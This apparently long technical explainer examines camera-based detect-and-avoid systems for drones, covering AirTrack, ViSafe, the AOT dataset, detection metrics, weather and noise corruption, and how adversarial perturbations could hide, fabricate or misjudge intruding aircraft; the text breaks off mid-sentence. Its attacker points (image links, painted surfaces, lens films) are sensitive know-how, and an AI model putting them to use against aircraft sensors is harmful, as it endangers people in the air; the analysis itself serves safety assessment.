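# Perturbation attacks on camera-based detection of other aircraft for detect-and-avoid

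## How cameras spot other aircraft, and how their images can be altered

Detect-and-avoid (DAA) is the ability of an aircraft to notice other air traffic and manoeuvre to stay clear of it. In a light aircraft in good weather, the pilot does this by looking out of the window. A drone flying beyond its operator's line of sight must rely on sensors and software instead. Some drones use cameras and a neural network, a program trained on many labelled images to pick out aircraft.

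Fog, sensor noise and motion blur can degrade the output of such networks, and so can a pattern that an attacker has computed to cause errors. The drone may then miss an aircraft, react to one that does not exist, or misjudge the distance to a real one.

Engineers call the aircraft carrying the camera the "ownship" and call any other aircraft it must detect an "intruder". Apart from a collision itself, they most want to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come closer than 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time.

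### Why a small drone would carry cameras

Airliners avoid one another mainly by radio. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the system now mandatory on large aircraft, which sends out an interrogation signal. The transponder of any nearby aircraft replies with its identity and altitude, and the delay before the reply gives the distance. Many aircraft also broadcast their satellite-derived position through a system called ADS-B. Jet transports now have roughly one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, though air traffic control and flight planning also contribute to this low rate.

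All of this depends on equipment in the other aircraft. Katz and colleagues note that gliders and ultralights may have no transponder. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) also lists balloons, rogue drones and aircraft whose transponder has failed. To detect these "non-cooperative" intruders, the ownship needs a sensor that doesn't rely on their equipment. The usual candidates are radar, infrared and ordinary cameras.

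Radar measures distance directly and works at night, but it is often too heavy and uses too much power for a small drone. Ghosh and colleagues reject it for those reasons, and Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) also cite its cost in *Demonstrating ViSafe*. The ViSafe payload weighs about 1.6 kg, including six cameras, a computer, a navigation unit and the casing. Cameras also emit nothing, so they need no radio spectrum. But a camera records only brightness, so software has to infer everything else, including the intruder's distance.

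Amazon's drone delivery service, Prime Air, is the clearest commercial user of camera-based detection. In its comments on a US rule proposed in August 2025, Amazon describes an onboard computer vision system that detects planes, helicopters, balloons and paragliders. In a letter reported by Reuters in March 2026 (Shepardson, 2026), Prime Air credited its detect-and-avoid system with averting two potential collisions in more than 70,000 flights. Amazon supplied those figures during a policy dispute. The service is growing quickly. *Amazon to Expand Drone Delivery to Nearly 500 U.S. Cities* (Walsh, 2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target date for the expansion.

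The dispute is over who must watch for whom. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Under certain conditions, it would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. The exceptions include aircraft using airports and heliports, busy controlled airspace and the most densely populated areas. The final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Amazon wants the FAA to require drones to detect silent aircraft in more places than the proposal does, though it does not insist on cameras. Other developers are trying other sensors. Projects the FAA funded in October include a ground-based system from General Atomics and a test of passive radar (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Awards $12 Million for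 BVLOS Drone Research*).

### AirTrack, step by step

Commercial operators publish little about how their detectors work, so the most useful example is an academic one. Ghosh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built AirTrack and tested it in the air, both on a Cessna light aircraft among ordinary traffic and on a drone flying towards a helicopter. AirTrack takes two successive greyscale frames of 2,448 by 2,048 pixels and outputs a list of tracked aircraft, with a position, a distance and a time to closest approach for each. The team keeps the frames at full size because it wants to detect aircraft a kilometre or more away, and shrinking the images would discard most of the few pixels such aircraft occupy.

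The camera moves with the drone, so the background shifts between frames, and the intruder's own motion stands out only after software aligns the frames to cancel that shift. A neural network estimates how far each part of the scene has moved and attaches a confidence to each estimate, and the software discards estimates with low confidence. The network uses a crop from the lower centre of the frame, because open sky has almost no texture to match. Most of its training pairs consisted of a frame and a copy warped by a random but known amount, and the network learned to recover the warp.

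*Full-frame detection.* The two aligned frames then go into a larger network, the primary detector. Its output is a grid of 306 by 256 cells (about 78,000), one for each block of 8 by 8 pixels. The network scores each cell for the presence of an aircraft's centre, and the map of these scores is called the heatmap. Four other maps give the size of the aircraft's bounding box, the exact position of the centre within the cell, the movement of the centre since the previous frame, and the logarithm of the distance. Software finds the peaks in the heatmap and reads the other four maps only at those peaks.

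Such a network is hard to train because nearly all of the cells are empty, so it could be right almost all the time by outputting "no aircraft" everywhere. The team used focal loss, a loss function that gives little weight to cells the network already scores correctly. If the network gives a cell a score of p, the penalty is multiplied by (1 − p)^α for a true centre and by p^α for an empty cell. Hard cells, such as a faint aircraft or a bird-like speck, therefore have the most influence on training. The target heatmap also marks at least a 3-by-3 patch of cells around each centre, because a distant aircraft would otherwise give the network only one cell to learn from.

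AirTrack cuts a 512 by 512 pixel window around each of the four highest peaks and runs a second detector on these crops. It does not check lower-ranked candidates again. Together the four windows hold about a fifth of the pixels in the frame, so the system can use a heavier network at this stage.

*Rejecting false detections.* A small classification network then takes the area around each detected box and labels it aircraft or not aircraft. The team trained it on the detectors' mistakes. With this classifier, the detectors can run at a low confidence threshold, which catches more real aircraft but also produces more false detections for the classifier to remove. In the team's tests, the classifier cut false detections from 0.0111 to 0.0018 per image. At ten frames a second, that is a drop from about one every nine seconds to about one a minute.

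The software links detections in successive frames into a track when it identifies them as the same aircraft. AirTrack uses the predicted movement of the aircraft's centre to estimate where the aircraft was in the previous frame, then checks whether an existing track was close to that point. If one was, AirTrack adds the detection to it. Otherwise, it starts a new track, which doesn't include the motion information from the old one.

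AirTrack takes the distance directly from the network's distance map. For motion, it uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that blends a prediction of the object's position with each new measurement. The filter estimates the aircraft's speed across the image, and multiplying that speed by the angle one pixel covers gives the angular rate. Two aircraft on straight converging courses keep a constant bearing to each other, so a dangerous intruder may have an angular rate close to zero. The main sign of danger is then that the intruder grows larger in the image.

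AirTrack turns that growth into a time. If the box has area a₁ at one moment and a₂ after an interval Δt, the time to closest approach is

Δt / (√(a₂ / a₁) − 1).

The formula works because an object's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance. Suppose a box is 10 pixels wide and, one second later, 11 pixels wide. The ratio is 1.1 and the remaining time is 10 seconds. If the network had estimated the second width at 10.5 pixels, the calculated time would be 20 seconds. A change to the image can therefore be dangerous without hiding the aircraft, because an error of half a pixel doubles the estimated time remaining.

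The networks learned this from the Airborne Object Tracking (AOT) dataset, which Amazon Prime Air released in 2021 for a public competition. It holds around 5,000 two-minute flight sequences, 164 hours in total, with more than 3.3 million labelled images containing airborne objects. The middle half of the labelled distances runs from about 600 to 2,000 m, and the objects cover between 4 and 1,000 square pixels. Roughly 55% of the planned encounters would qualify as potential collision courses. Four fifths of the targets are above the horizon and only 5% of the sequences have poor visibility, so a network trained on AOT has had limited training on harder conditions such as poor visibility and aircraft seen against the ground.

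### What ViSafe kept and changed

ViSafe, from a Carnegie Mellon team that overlaps with AirTrack's, puts AirTrack on a drone that acts on its output. Kapoor and colleagues kept AirTrack's alignment network, two detectors, classifier, method of linking detections and AOT training data. They run the whole system on video from two cameras at eight frames a second, on a computer small enough for the drone to carry.

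ViSafe halves AirTrack's detector input in each direction, to 1,224 by 1,024 pixels, so the same aircraft at the same distance covers a quarter as many pixels. This change affects everything that depends on target size.

The other large change is that ViSafe combines detections across cameras. It converts each detection into a three-dimensional position, and a detection from either camera can update the same track. Kapoor and colleagues found the distance estimates noisier than the angles. An angle depends only on where the aircraft appears in the image, while the distance is a neural network's estimate from a single view. When one Kalman filter handled both, the noisy distances made the angle estimates worse, so the team used a separate filter for each. An avoidance controller uses the resulting tracks to change the drone's course, and the team tested the combined system in simulation and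 in flight.

### Scoring a detector of tiny objects

Two numbers describe how well a detector performs at a given confidence threshold. Recall is the share of real aircraft that it detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real aircraft. In symbols, with TP for correct detections, FP for false ones and FN for missed aircraft:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

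Suppose that 100 aircraft appear in a set of images and the detector outputs 50 boxes, 48 of them on aircraft. Its precision is 96% and its recall is 48%. Without its classifier, AirTrack has a precision of 95% and a recall of 48%. The classifier raises precision to 99% but lowers recall to 46%, so the system outputs fewer false boxes but misses a few more aircraft.

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Air-to-Air Visual Detection of Micro-UAVs*, used AP to compare eight standard detectors on pictures of one small drone taken from another, and found scores from 69.5 to 82.4. AP is convenient for comparing models, but a drone flies with one threshold, and a fall in AP does not by itself show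 how many aircraft the drone will miss at that threshold.

A detection counts as correct if the predicted box fits the true box closely enough. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, boxes that don't overlap score 0, and a common convention accepts a detection at 0.5 or more.

The same pixel error lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. If the true and predicted boxes are both 100 by 100 pixels and the prediction is off by 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the IoU is 0.92. With boxes of 8 by 8 pixels and the same error, the IoU is 0.39, which counts as a miss.

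Heatmaps are used largely because very small targets are hard to match by box overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU). Many standard detectors, including versions 2 to 5 of the YOLO family, start from preset boxes, called anchors, and learn by matching them to true boxes according to their overlap. When a target is only a few pixels wide, hardly any anchor overlaps it well enough, and a slight shift changes which ones do. A heatmap detector needs only a peak at about the right place. AirTrack also avoids IoU when linking detections, using the distance between their centres instead. Ghosh and colleagues found that AirTrack reached 46 to 48% recall, against 33% for a YOLOv5 detector with a standard tracker. This result favours the heatmap, but AirTrack's alignment step and second look at each candidate may also have contributed.

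### How early is early enough

A system with recall below 50% could still be useful for safety, because that figure includes aircraft at every distance, many of them more than a kilometre away. The system needs to be tracking an intruder by the time the ownship has to turn. ASTM International, a standards body, addresses this in specification F3442, whose 2020 edition covers drones up to 25 ft in their largest dimension that fly slower than 100 knots. Ghosh and colleagues read it as requiring the system to track an intruder with at least 95% probability at a certain range, estimate the distance to within 15%, and keep the error in angular rate under a limit.

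The range depends on how fast the drone flies and how sharply it can turn. These are the values that Ghosh and colleagues take from the standard for an angular-rate error of at most 0.9 degrees per second:

| Drone's cruise speed | Drone's turn rate | Range at which it needs 95% tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 knots | 63.05°/s | 1,222 m |
| 60 knots | 10.51°/s | 963 m |
| 60 knots | 31.53°/s | 703 m |
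| 90 knots | 7.01°/s | 1,018 m |
| 90 knots | 21.02°/s | 666 m |

At a given speed, a drone that turns faster can notice the intruder later and still avoid it. The slowest drone needs the longest warning, presumably because it takes longer to get out of the way.

AirTrack keeps its probability of track above 95% out to 700 m. Ghosh and colleagues therefore conclude that it meets the standard for two of the five configurations, those that need 703 m and 666 m, though it meets the 703 m requirement only by rounding. The standard does not specify how to compute the probability of track. The team used the tracker's recall on AOT images at each distance, and a different interpretation could change the result.

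The margin is also thin for angular rate, where AirTrack's average error is 0.85 degrees per second against the limit of 0.9. There is more margin for distance, where the median error stays within 15% out to about 1.5 km. A drone flying at 60 knots and a light aircraft approaching head-on at 120 knots close a 700 m gap in under eight seconds. An alteration to the image that shortened the reliable range by a couple of hundred metres, or added a little jitter to the position of the box, would put AirTrack outside the limits in every row of the table.

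### Ways to alter the image

A corruption is a change to an image that nobody optimised, such as sensor noise, blur from vibration, fog or low light. An adversarial perturbation is computed to make a particular kind of model fail. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors on a fixed set of images, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the errors. The resulting change can be far less visible than fog and do more damage, because it alters the image in the ways that affect the network most.

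Attackers can alter images digitally or physically. A digital attack changes pixel values after the camera has recorded them. Researchers usually limit it with an L-infinity budget, the most that any single pixel may change. In 8-bit images such as those of AOT, a budget of 8/255 means that no pixel may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. A physical attack changes something in front of the sensor, and its pattern must still affect the network despite distance, viewing angle, lighting and the camera's own processing. Physical attacks often use a patch, a visible pattern confined to one region of the image or one surface in the world. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on many images, so the attacker does not have to compute a new one for every frame.

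The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the medium. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each pixel influences the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have them and must either query the system repeatedly or build the pattern on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one. A successful white-box attack shows that the weakness exists, but it is weaker evidence of what an outsider could do.

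For DAA the useful way to sort attacks is by what happens to the track:

- Vanishing makes a real aircraft go undetected. In a pipeline like AirTrack, the peak in the heatmap drops below the threshold, or the classifier rejects the aircraft as a false detection.
- Fabrication makes the detector report an aircraft that is not there. The drone may then manoeuvre for nothing, or false peaks may take up places among the four that get a closer look.
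- A wrong size or distance leaves the aircraft detected but misjudged, which distorts the estimated time to closest approach.

An ordinary corruption can cause any of the three as well, only without aim.

Researchers have measured how image corruption affects air-to-air detectors, but there appears to be no published test of an optimised attack on one. The evidence on such attacks comes from work on ground vehicles, overhead images and infrared targets. The targets in that work are often much larger in the image than a distant aircraft, and the attacker is often much better placed.

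An attacker could act at four points between the intruder and the network. An attacker with access to the drone's computer, or to the link that carries the images, could change the image data. Someone able to paint or cover the intruder could change its surface. An attacker could also change the scene around the intruder by putting something in the sky or on the ground within the camera's view. Finally, an attacker could put a mark or a translucent film on the ownship's lens, which would affect every frame.

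## How few pixels a distant aircraft fills

Whichever of these four points an attacker chooses, the intruder takes up very little of the picture. If an object is W metres wide and d metres away, its width in the image in pixels is

w = f × W / d,

where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. For a frame that is N pixels wide and takes in an angle A,

f = (N / 2) / tan(A / 2).

For example, a camera with AirTrack's frame width of 2,448 pixels and a 48-degree view has a focal length f of about 2,750 pixels, which is half the frame width (1,224 pixels) divided by the tangent of 24 degrees (0.445). At 1,000 m, a light aircraft's 11 m wingspan is about 30 pixels wide in the image, and a 1 m panel mounted on the aircraft is less than 3 pixels wide.

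| Distance | Light aircraft, 11 m | Panel, 1 m | Small drone, 0.35 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 15 px | 1.4 px | 0.5 px |
| 1,000 m | 30 px | 2.7 px | 1.0 px |
| 700 m | 43 px | 3.9 px | 1.4 px |
| 300 m | 101 px | 9.2 px | 3.2 px |
| 100 m | 302 px | 27.5 px | 9.6 px |

Wingspan alone overstates how much of the image an aircraft fills. Watson, Ramirez and Salud (2009), in *Predicting Visibility of Aircraft*, a NASA study of how well people can see aircraft, give the Cessna 172 a wingspan of 10.92 m but a height of only 2.68 m. Head-on at 1,000 m, it fits in a box 30 pixels wide and 7 high, and most of that box is background. A wing seen edge-on is perhaps 0.2 m thick, or half a pixel, and the cabin is roughly 1 m wide, or about 3 pixels.

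These sizes agree with the AOT data. Over the dataset's typical distances, 600 to 2,000 m, the Cessna's box would shrink from about 620 to 56 square pixels, well inside the labelled range of 4 to 1,000. General-purpose detectors do poorly on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 square pixels), according to *Challenges in Close-Proximity Safe and Seamless Operation of Manned and Unmanned Aircraft* (2022). Practically every object in AOT is smaller than that.

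Kapoor and colleagues used the same geometry to estimate how far away ViSafe can reliably track an intruder. AirTrack had achieved 95% tracking of a helicopter with a 4.27 m frontal diagonal out to about 700 m, where the helicopter spanned 14 pixels, so they took 14 pixels as the minimum. On their camera, an intruder spans 14 pixels at a distance of 163.2 times its frontal diagonal. This gives 287 m for the six-rotor drone they flew as an intruder and 525 m for their larger winged one. For a drone with a 0.35 m frontal diagonal, it would give 57 m.

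Those ranges may be optimistic. They imply a focal length of 2,285 pixels (14 × 163.2), which fits the camera's full-size frame, but ViSafe's detector receives frames of half that width and height. An intruder at the calculated limit would span about 7 pixels in the detector's input.

### The same panel seen from a car

Much of the evidence on optimised attacks comes from road scenes, where an attacker's panel fills far more pixels because the relevant objects are close. A car camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has a focal length of about 1,660 pixels, shorter than the example aircraft camera's. Even so, a 1 m panel 20 m away is about 83 pixels wide in its image and covers about 6,900 square pixels. In the aircraft camera's image, the same panel at 1,000 m covers about 7.6 square pixels, roughly 1/900 of that area.

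At 1,000 m, the panel is about a third as wide as one of AirTrack's output cells, which are 8 pixels across. In the car camera's image, the panel would be ten cells wide on the same grid.

The gap narrows as the intruder approaches, to a ratio of about 80 at 300 m and 9 at 100 m. The panel would fill 83 pixels in the aircraft camera, as it does in the car camera, only from 33 m away. A 60-knot drone and a 120-knot light aircraft meeting head-on would collide about a third of a second later.

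### What a few pixels can record

A camera needs at least two pixels to record a light stripe beside a dark one. Finer stripes blend into grey or appear as a coarser pattern that isn't there. The narrowest pair of stripes the example camera could record is 73 cm wide at 1,000 m and 22 cm wide at 300 m. For the car camera at 20 m, the limit is 2.4 cm. At long range, a printed pattern can therefore do little more than change the panel's average brightness.

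Blur makes the real limit coarser than this. In *DragonflEYE*, a doctoral thesis on a camera system for sensing collisions, Minwalla (2013) modelled how far a single point of light would spread across the sensor. The lens and sensor alone produced a spot about 2 pixels wide at half its peak brightness. A helicopter's vibration during a 75-millisecond exposure raised the width to 5 pixels, and light scattering over 6.4 km of air raised it further to 7.5. The exposure was a deliberate worst case, and a shorter one would reduce the vibration's share. Still, 5 pixels on the example camera span 1.8 m at 1,000 m, wider than the Cessna's cabin.

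Haze weakens whatever contrast survives the blur. Koschmieder's law, which *Single-Pixel Near-Infrared 3D Image Reconstruction in Outdoor Conditions* sets out, makes the apparent contrast at distance z equal to

C = C₀ × e^(−βz),

where C₀ is the contrast at close range and β measures how strongly the air scatters light. The usual definition of visibility is the distance at which contrast has dropped to 5%, which is about 3/β. If visibility is 5 km, an aircraft 1 km away keeps 55% of its contrast and one 2 km away keeps 30%.

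Once the target is smaller than a pixel, its contrast falls for another reason. The pixel averages all the light that reaches it. If an object of brightness L fills a fraction φ of the pixel, and the background has brightness B, the pixel records φL + (1 − φ)B. Its contrast with the surrounding pixels is then

φ × (L − B) / B,

which is the object's true contrast multiplied by the fraction of the pixel it fills.

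The 0.35 m drone at 2,000 m, treated as a solid square half as bright as the sky, fills 23% of one pixel, so its contrast falls from 50% to about 12%. In an 8-bit image where the sky has a value of 200, the drone lowers that pixel by 23 steps. A 2-pixel blur would leave about a fifth of this, or about 5 steps, in the central pixel. An attacker with access to the image data and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which researchers treat as barely visible, could change any pixel by up to 8 steps, more than the blurred drone does.

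Watson and colleagues found that people's ability to see a very small image depends roughly on its contrast added up over its area. An aircraft's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance, so the range at which people can see it varies with the square root of its contrast. Halving the contrast shortens the range by about 30%. The study tested people looking at plain grey backgrounds, so this is only a guide for cameras.

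A distant aircraft can also disappear without any change in its size if its average brightness matches the sky's. An object that filled many pixels would still show windows, edges and shadows, but one a few pixels wide shows almost nothing except its average brightness. In Minwalla's simulations, the signal vanished at every distance when target and background reflected equally. Real aircraft also pass through this condition. Martin, Riseley and Ford (2021), in *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course*, filmed an approaching aircraft that changed between darker and brighter than the cloudy sky behind it.

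Even so, detection at very small sizes is possible in good conditions. In *An Assessment of the Triangulation Capabilities of a Multi-Site All-Sky Infrared Camera* (2026), infrared cameras on the ground identified half of the passing aircraft at an apparent wingspan of 1.8 pixels, or 1.5 pixels with passes near the horizon excluded. However, these cameras were fixed and looked upwards, and identifying half of all passes is much less demanding than ASTM's 95% tracking requirement.

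Dey, Geyer and colleagues (2009), in *Passive, long-range detection of Aircraft*, used ordinary cameras pointed at the sky from the ground. Aircraft three miles away were a few pixels across. Their first filter picked out small spots that were brighter or darker than their surroundings. When set to catch 95% of the aircraft, it also marked 120 false spots per frame. A classifier that examined the shape of each spot cut this sixfold, to 20 per frame, and following the spots from frame to frame then cut it more than 500-fold, to 0.035.

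### Constant bearing and late growth

Time can make up for missing pixels, but an aircraft on a collision course offers less to see over time than other traffic does. Let r be the line from the ownship to the intruder at the start, and let T be the time until they collide. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, the line after t seconds is

r × (1 − t/T).

The line of sight to an intruder on a collision course gets steadily shorter and never changes direction. The intruder therefore stays at one point in the image, while traffic that will miss drifts across it. Vibration shakes the intruder's image, but as Minwalla points out, it shakes the horizon by the same amount, so the intruder's height above the horizon hardly changes.

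*Limitations of the See-and-Avoid Principle* (Hobbs, 1991), a review for Australian accident investigators, lists this lack of apparent motion among the reasons pilots fail to see each other, because human vision detects movement better than stationary objects. Software can have the same weakness. Martin and colleagues expect that methods that subtract one frame from the next, and networks trained only on moving targets, would probably fail on a true collision course. AirTrack aligns a pair of frames to bring out an intruder's own motion, which presumably helps least on such a course. Its training data offers some protection, since more than half of the planned encounters in AOT are potential collision courses.

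The bearing of an intruder that is going to miss drifts slowly at first. At distance d, with closing speed v and miss distance m, it changes by about m × v / d² radians per second. For a 500 ft miss at a closing speed of 180 knots (93 m/s), the drift at 1,000 m is 0.8 degrees per second. AirTrack's average angular-rate error of 0.85 degrees per second is enough to make that miss look like a collision, or the reverse. At 500 m the drift is four times as fast, and the two cases are much easier to tell apart.

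With so little sideways movement, the main visible change is growth, and most of it comes at the end. Since distance is closing speed multiplied by the time remaining, the width of the intruder is f × W divided by v × t, with t now the time left. Each halving of the time left doubles the width. For the 11 m aircraft, the example camera, a closing speed of 180 knots and ten frames a second:

| Distance | Time left | Frames left | Width | Growth per frame |
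|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 21.6 s | 216 | 15 px | 0.07 px |
| 1,000 m | 10.8 s | 108 | 30 px | 0.3 px |
| 700 m | 7.6 s | 76 | 43 px | 0.6 px |
| 300 m | 3.2 s | 32 | 101 px | 3 px |
| 100 m | 1.1 s | 11 | 302 px | 28 px |

During the first ten seconds or so, the aircraft widens by only about 15 pixels. As it closes from 300 m to 100 m, it widens by 200 pixels in about two seconds.

The box grows slowly at long range, which makes the time to closest approach hard to estimate. Suppose the network measures the box at 2,000 m and again one second later, when the true width has risen from 15.1 to 15.9 pixels. If it measures the second width half a pixel too small, the formula gives more than a minute to closest approach when the true time is about 21 seconds. A tracker that averages over many frames can reduce this error if the mistakes are random, but not if haze or a mark on the lens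 biases every frame in the same direction.

Hobbs gives a more demanding example, in which a light aircraft meets a military jet at a closing speed of 600 knots. The oncoming aircraft spans half a degree three seconds before impact, one degree at 1.5 seconds and four degrees at 0.38 seconds. On the example camera, those angles cover 24, 48 and 192 pixels. Most encounters have lower closing speeds, since only about a quarter are head-on and many involve slower aircraft.

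The warning time needed depends on whether a pilot or a computer is reacting. Hobbs cites an estimate by the US aviation regulator that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds after seeing another aircraft, including 5 to recognise that the two are on a collision course. At 180 knots, 12.5 seconds is 1,160 m. A computer can react faster, but the aircraft still needs time to turn. Dey and colleagues calculated that an aggressively manoeuvring drone flying at 40 to 60 knots must detect an intruder 700 to 2,100 m away, depending on the speeds of both. At those distances, the 11 m aircraft is 43 to 14 pixels wide.

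Software can achieve detection distances like these when it combines faint evidence from many frames. Martin and colleagues tested such a detector with a camera on the ground under an airport's approach path, so that landing aircraft flew almost straight at it. With the threshold set just high enough to avoid all false alarms, the mean detection range was 1,635 m. The camera was on a tripod, and the team chose the threshold on the same recordings, so the range would probably be shorter from a drone in flight.

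Small intruders leave less time even at low speed. ViSafe's six-rotor intruder closed at 20 m/s and its winged one at 40 m/s. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that the system had at most 14.35 seconds with the first and 13.12 seconds with the second, or about 115 and 105 frames at eight frames a second. By the same rule, a 0.35 m drone closing at 20 m/s would become reliably trackable less than 3 seconds before impact, leaving 23 frames to confirm the track and turn.

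## Clouds, ground clutter, weather and sensor noise

Detection ranges like these apply when the intruder stands out from its background, as it usually does against clear sky. Against a town, a forest or broken cloud, an aircraft a few pixels wide is hard to distinguish from thousands of other small dark and bright spots, called clutter.

### Aircraft below the horizon

A rough measure of how well a target stands out is

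|L − B| / σ,

where L is the aircraft's brightness, B is the average brightness around it, and σ is the typical variation in that surrounding brightness. Take an aircraft 20 steps darker than its surroundings in an 8-bit image. If the sky varies by about 2 steps from pixel to pixel, the ratio is 10 and the aircraft is hard to overlook. Fields, roofs and trees can vary by 20 steps, and then the ratio is 1. Averaging over neighbouring pixels suppresses random noise but does little against the ground, because a roof or a patch of hedge can be as large in the image as the aircraft.

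Ghosh and colleagues scored AirTrack separately for aircraft above and below the horizon, with and without the small network that rejects false detections:

| | Above horizon | Below horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, classifier off | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Recall, classifier on | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| False detections per image, classifier off | 0.0122 | 0.0175 |
| False detections per image, classifier on | 0.0012 | 0.0026 |

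With the classifier on, AirTrack misses 41% of aircraft above the horizon and 64% of those below it. At ten frames a second, it makes about one false detection every 83 seconds above the horizon and one every 38 seconds below it. Precision is 99% in both cases, so clutter mostly causes missed aircraft rather than false detections.

Some of this gap may come from the AOT training data, in which 80% of the targets are above the horizon, 1% on it and 19% below. Kapoor and colleagues report that ViSafe, trained on the same data, still struggles below the horizon and loses tracks when the background changes quickly, which they attribute to biases in the training set. The mix of targets also affects overall recall. Weighting AirTrack's two recall scores by the AOT shares would give about 54%, but its overall recall is 46%, probably because that figure also includes the team's own flight tests.

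AirTrack's frame alignment should help most against the ground, where there is texture to match. But Ghosh and colleagues trained the alignment network on affine warps, which can only shift, rotate, stretch or shear a whole frame. When a drone moves, nearby ground shifts across the image faster than distant ground, and no affine warp can cancel both exactly, so some ground detail will still appear to move, as an intruder would.

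Whether an intruder appears above or below the horizon depends mainly on its height relative to the drone. From a delivery drone cruising at 100 m, most light aircraft appear against the sky, unless a hill or a tower is behind them, while a helicopter climbing from a hospital pad appears against the ground. Two aircraft on a collision course in level flight are at the same height, so each appears level with the horizon, among treetops, distant hills and haze. Even with a height difference of 100 ft, an intruder 1,000 m away would be only about 84 pixels from the horizon in the example camera's image. The 1% figure for AOT presumably covers only aircraft that touch the horizon line, but it still suggests that detectors have had little training on this background.

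Sky can be cluttered as well, as Dey and colleagues found when their filter marked false spots in it.

### The AOT-C benchmark

Weather and sensor noise can degrade the image whatever the background. Arsenos and colleagues (2024), in *Common Corruptions for Enhancing and Evaluating Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection*, built AOT-C, the first benchmark of these effects on air-to-air detection. They added seven types of synthetic corruption, covering weather and camera faults, to images from AOT at four severities each, then tested eight detectors on the results.

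Each detector gets one AP score for every combination of corruption and severity, 28 in all. The benchmark's overall score is their average:

AP_cor = (1/7) × Σ_c [(1/4) × Σ_s AP(c, s)],

where c runs over the corruptions and s over the severities. This weights a mild corruption as heavily as a severe one, and a rare corruption as heavily as one that a drone meets every winter morning.

Averaged over the eight detectors, AP falls from about 58 on clean images to 36 on corrupted ones. Sensor noise does the most damage. It lowers YOLOv5 from 64.6 to 32.5, and DETR, which uses a transformer (a network that relates every part of the image to every other part), from 58.7 to 6.3. The two are only six points apart on clean images, so clean AP is a poor predictor of how a detector will handle noise. Arsenos and colleagues found the YOLO family the most robust, and transformer-based and multi-stage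 detectors the most vulnerable. Fog and rain do little harm in this benchmark.

YOLOv5's published average under corruption is 51.4 in the text and 53.5 in the tables, while its seven per-corruption scores average 52.1. The loss from the clean score is 11 to 13 points whichever figure is right, so the main finding stands, but a two-point gap between detectors in this benchmark means little. The average also doesn't represent any single condition, because noise lowers YOLOv5's score by 32 points, while the other six corruptions lower it by roughly nine on average, to about 55.

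Noise is probably so harmful to tiny targets because their contrast can be close to the random variation in a pixel's photon count. This count fluctuates by about its square root, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons fluctuates by 1%, and one that collects 100 fluctuates by 10%. A 0.35 m drone 2,000 m away has a contrast of about 12% before blur, which is twelve times the fluctuation in good light (10,000 photons) but barely more than the fluctuation in dim light (100 photons).

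The large number of pixels makes sensor noise a bigger problem. AirTrack's frame has about 5 million pixels, so if the noise follows a normal distribution, about 6,800 pixels in every frame will be at least three standard deviations darker than they should be. Each will be an isolated dark speck that looks much like a very distant aircraft. Fog makes the aircraft fainter, but it also smooths away background detail that might be mistaken for one.

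If this explanation is right, low light should be much worse than rain, and one result from another field fits. *AegisBench* (2026) tests detectors that search for people on the ground in images taken from aircraft. Three detectors that lost at most 11% of their recall in rain lost all of it in low light.

### When a one-pixel error counts as a miss

Noise can lower AP even when the detector finds the aircraft, because it can shift a tiny box far enough to fail the overlap test.

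If a 4-by-4 box is one pixel too far right and one pixel too low, it shares 9 pixels with the true box, and together the two cover 23. The overlap is 9/23 = 0.39, below the 0.5 threshold, so the scoring software records both a miss and a false detection, although the detector found the aircraft. The same shift gives these overlaps at other sizes:

| Box | Overlap after a one-pixel diagonal shift |
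|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.14 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.39 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.53 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.62 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.78 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.88 |

A square box shifted diagonally passes only if it moves less than about 18% of its width in each direction. That is nearly 6 pixels for a 32-pixel box and less than three quarters of a pixel for a 4-pixel box.

Such a shift hardly matters for avoidance, since one pixel on the example camera is 0.02 degrees, or 36 cm at 1,000 m. An error in the box's size is more serious, because half a pixel can double the estimated time to closest approach. AP therefore overstates some of the damage from corruption, and it does not separate missed aircraft from misplaced boxes. Recall at a given distance, with a looser rule for matching boxes, is more useful for a safety assessment.

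### Why fog looks mild

Fog has surprisingly little effect on detector scores in AOT-C. One likely reason is that Arsenos and colleagues designed their corruptions to keep the target visible. This is sensible for comparing detectors, since none can find an aircraft that leaves no trace in the image, but it excludes the thicker fog in which a drone would be most likely to miss an intruder.

Two studies from 2026 went further, both using small drones as targets. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten levels of synthetic fog to video of drones filmed from the ground. The study was not about detect-and-avoid, and its targets were far larger in the image than a distant aircraft would be. The median drone in the test set was 93 pixels across, or about 31 after the software shrank the frame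 for the network.

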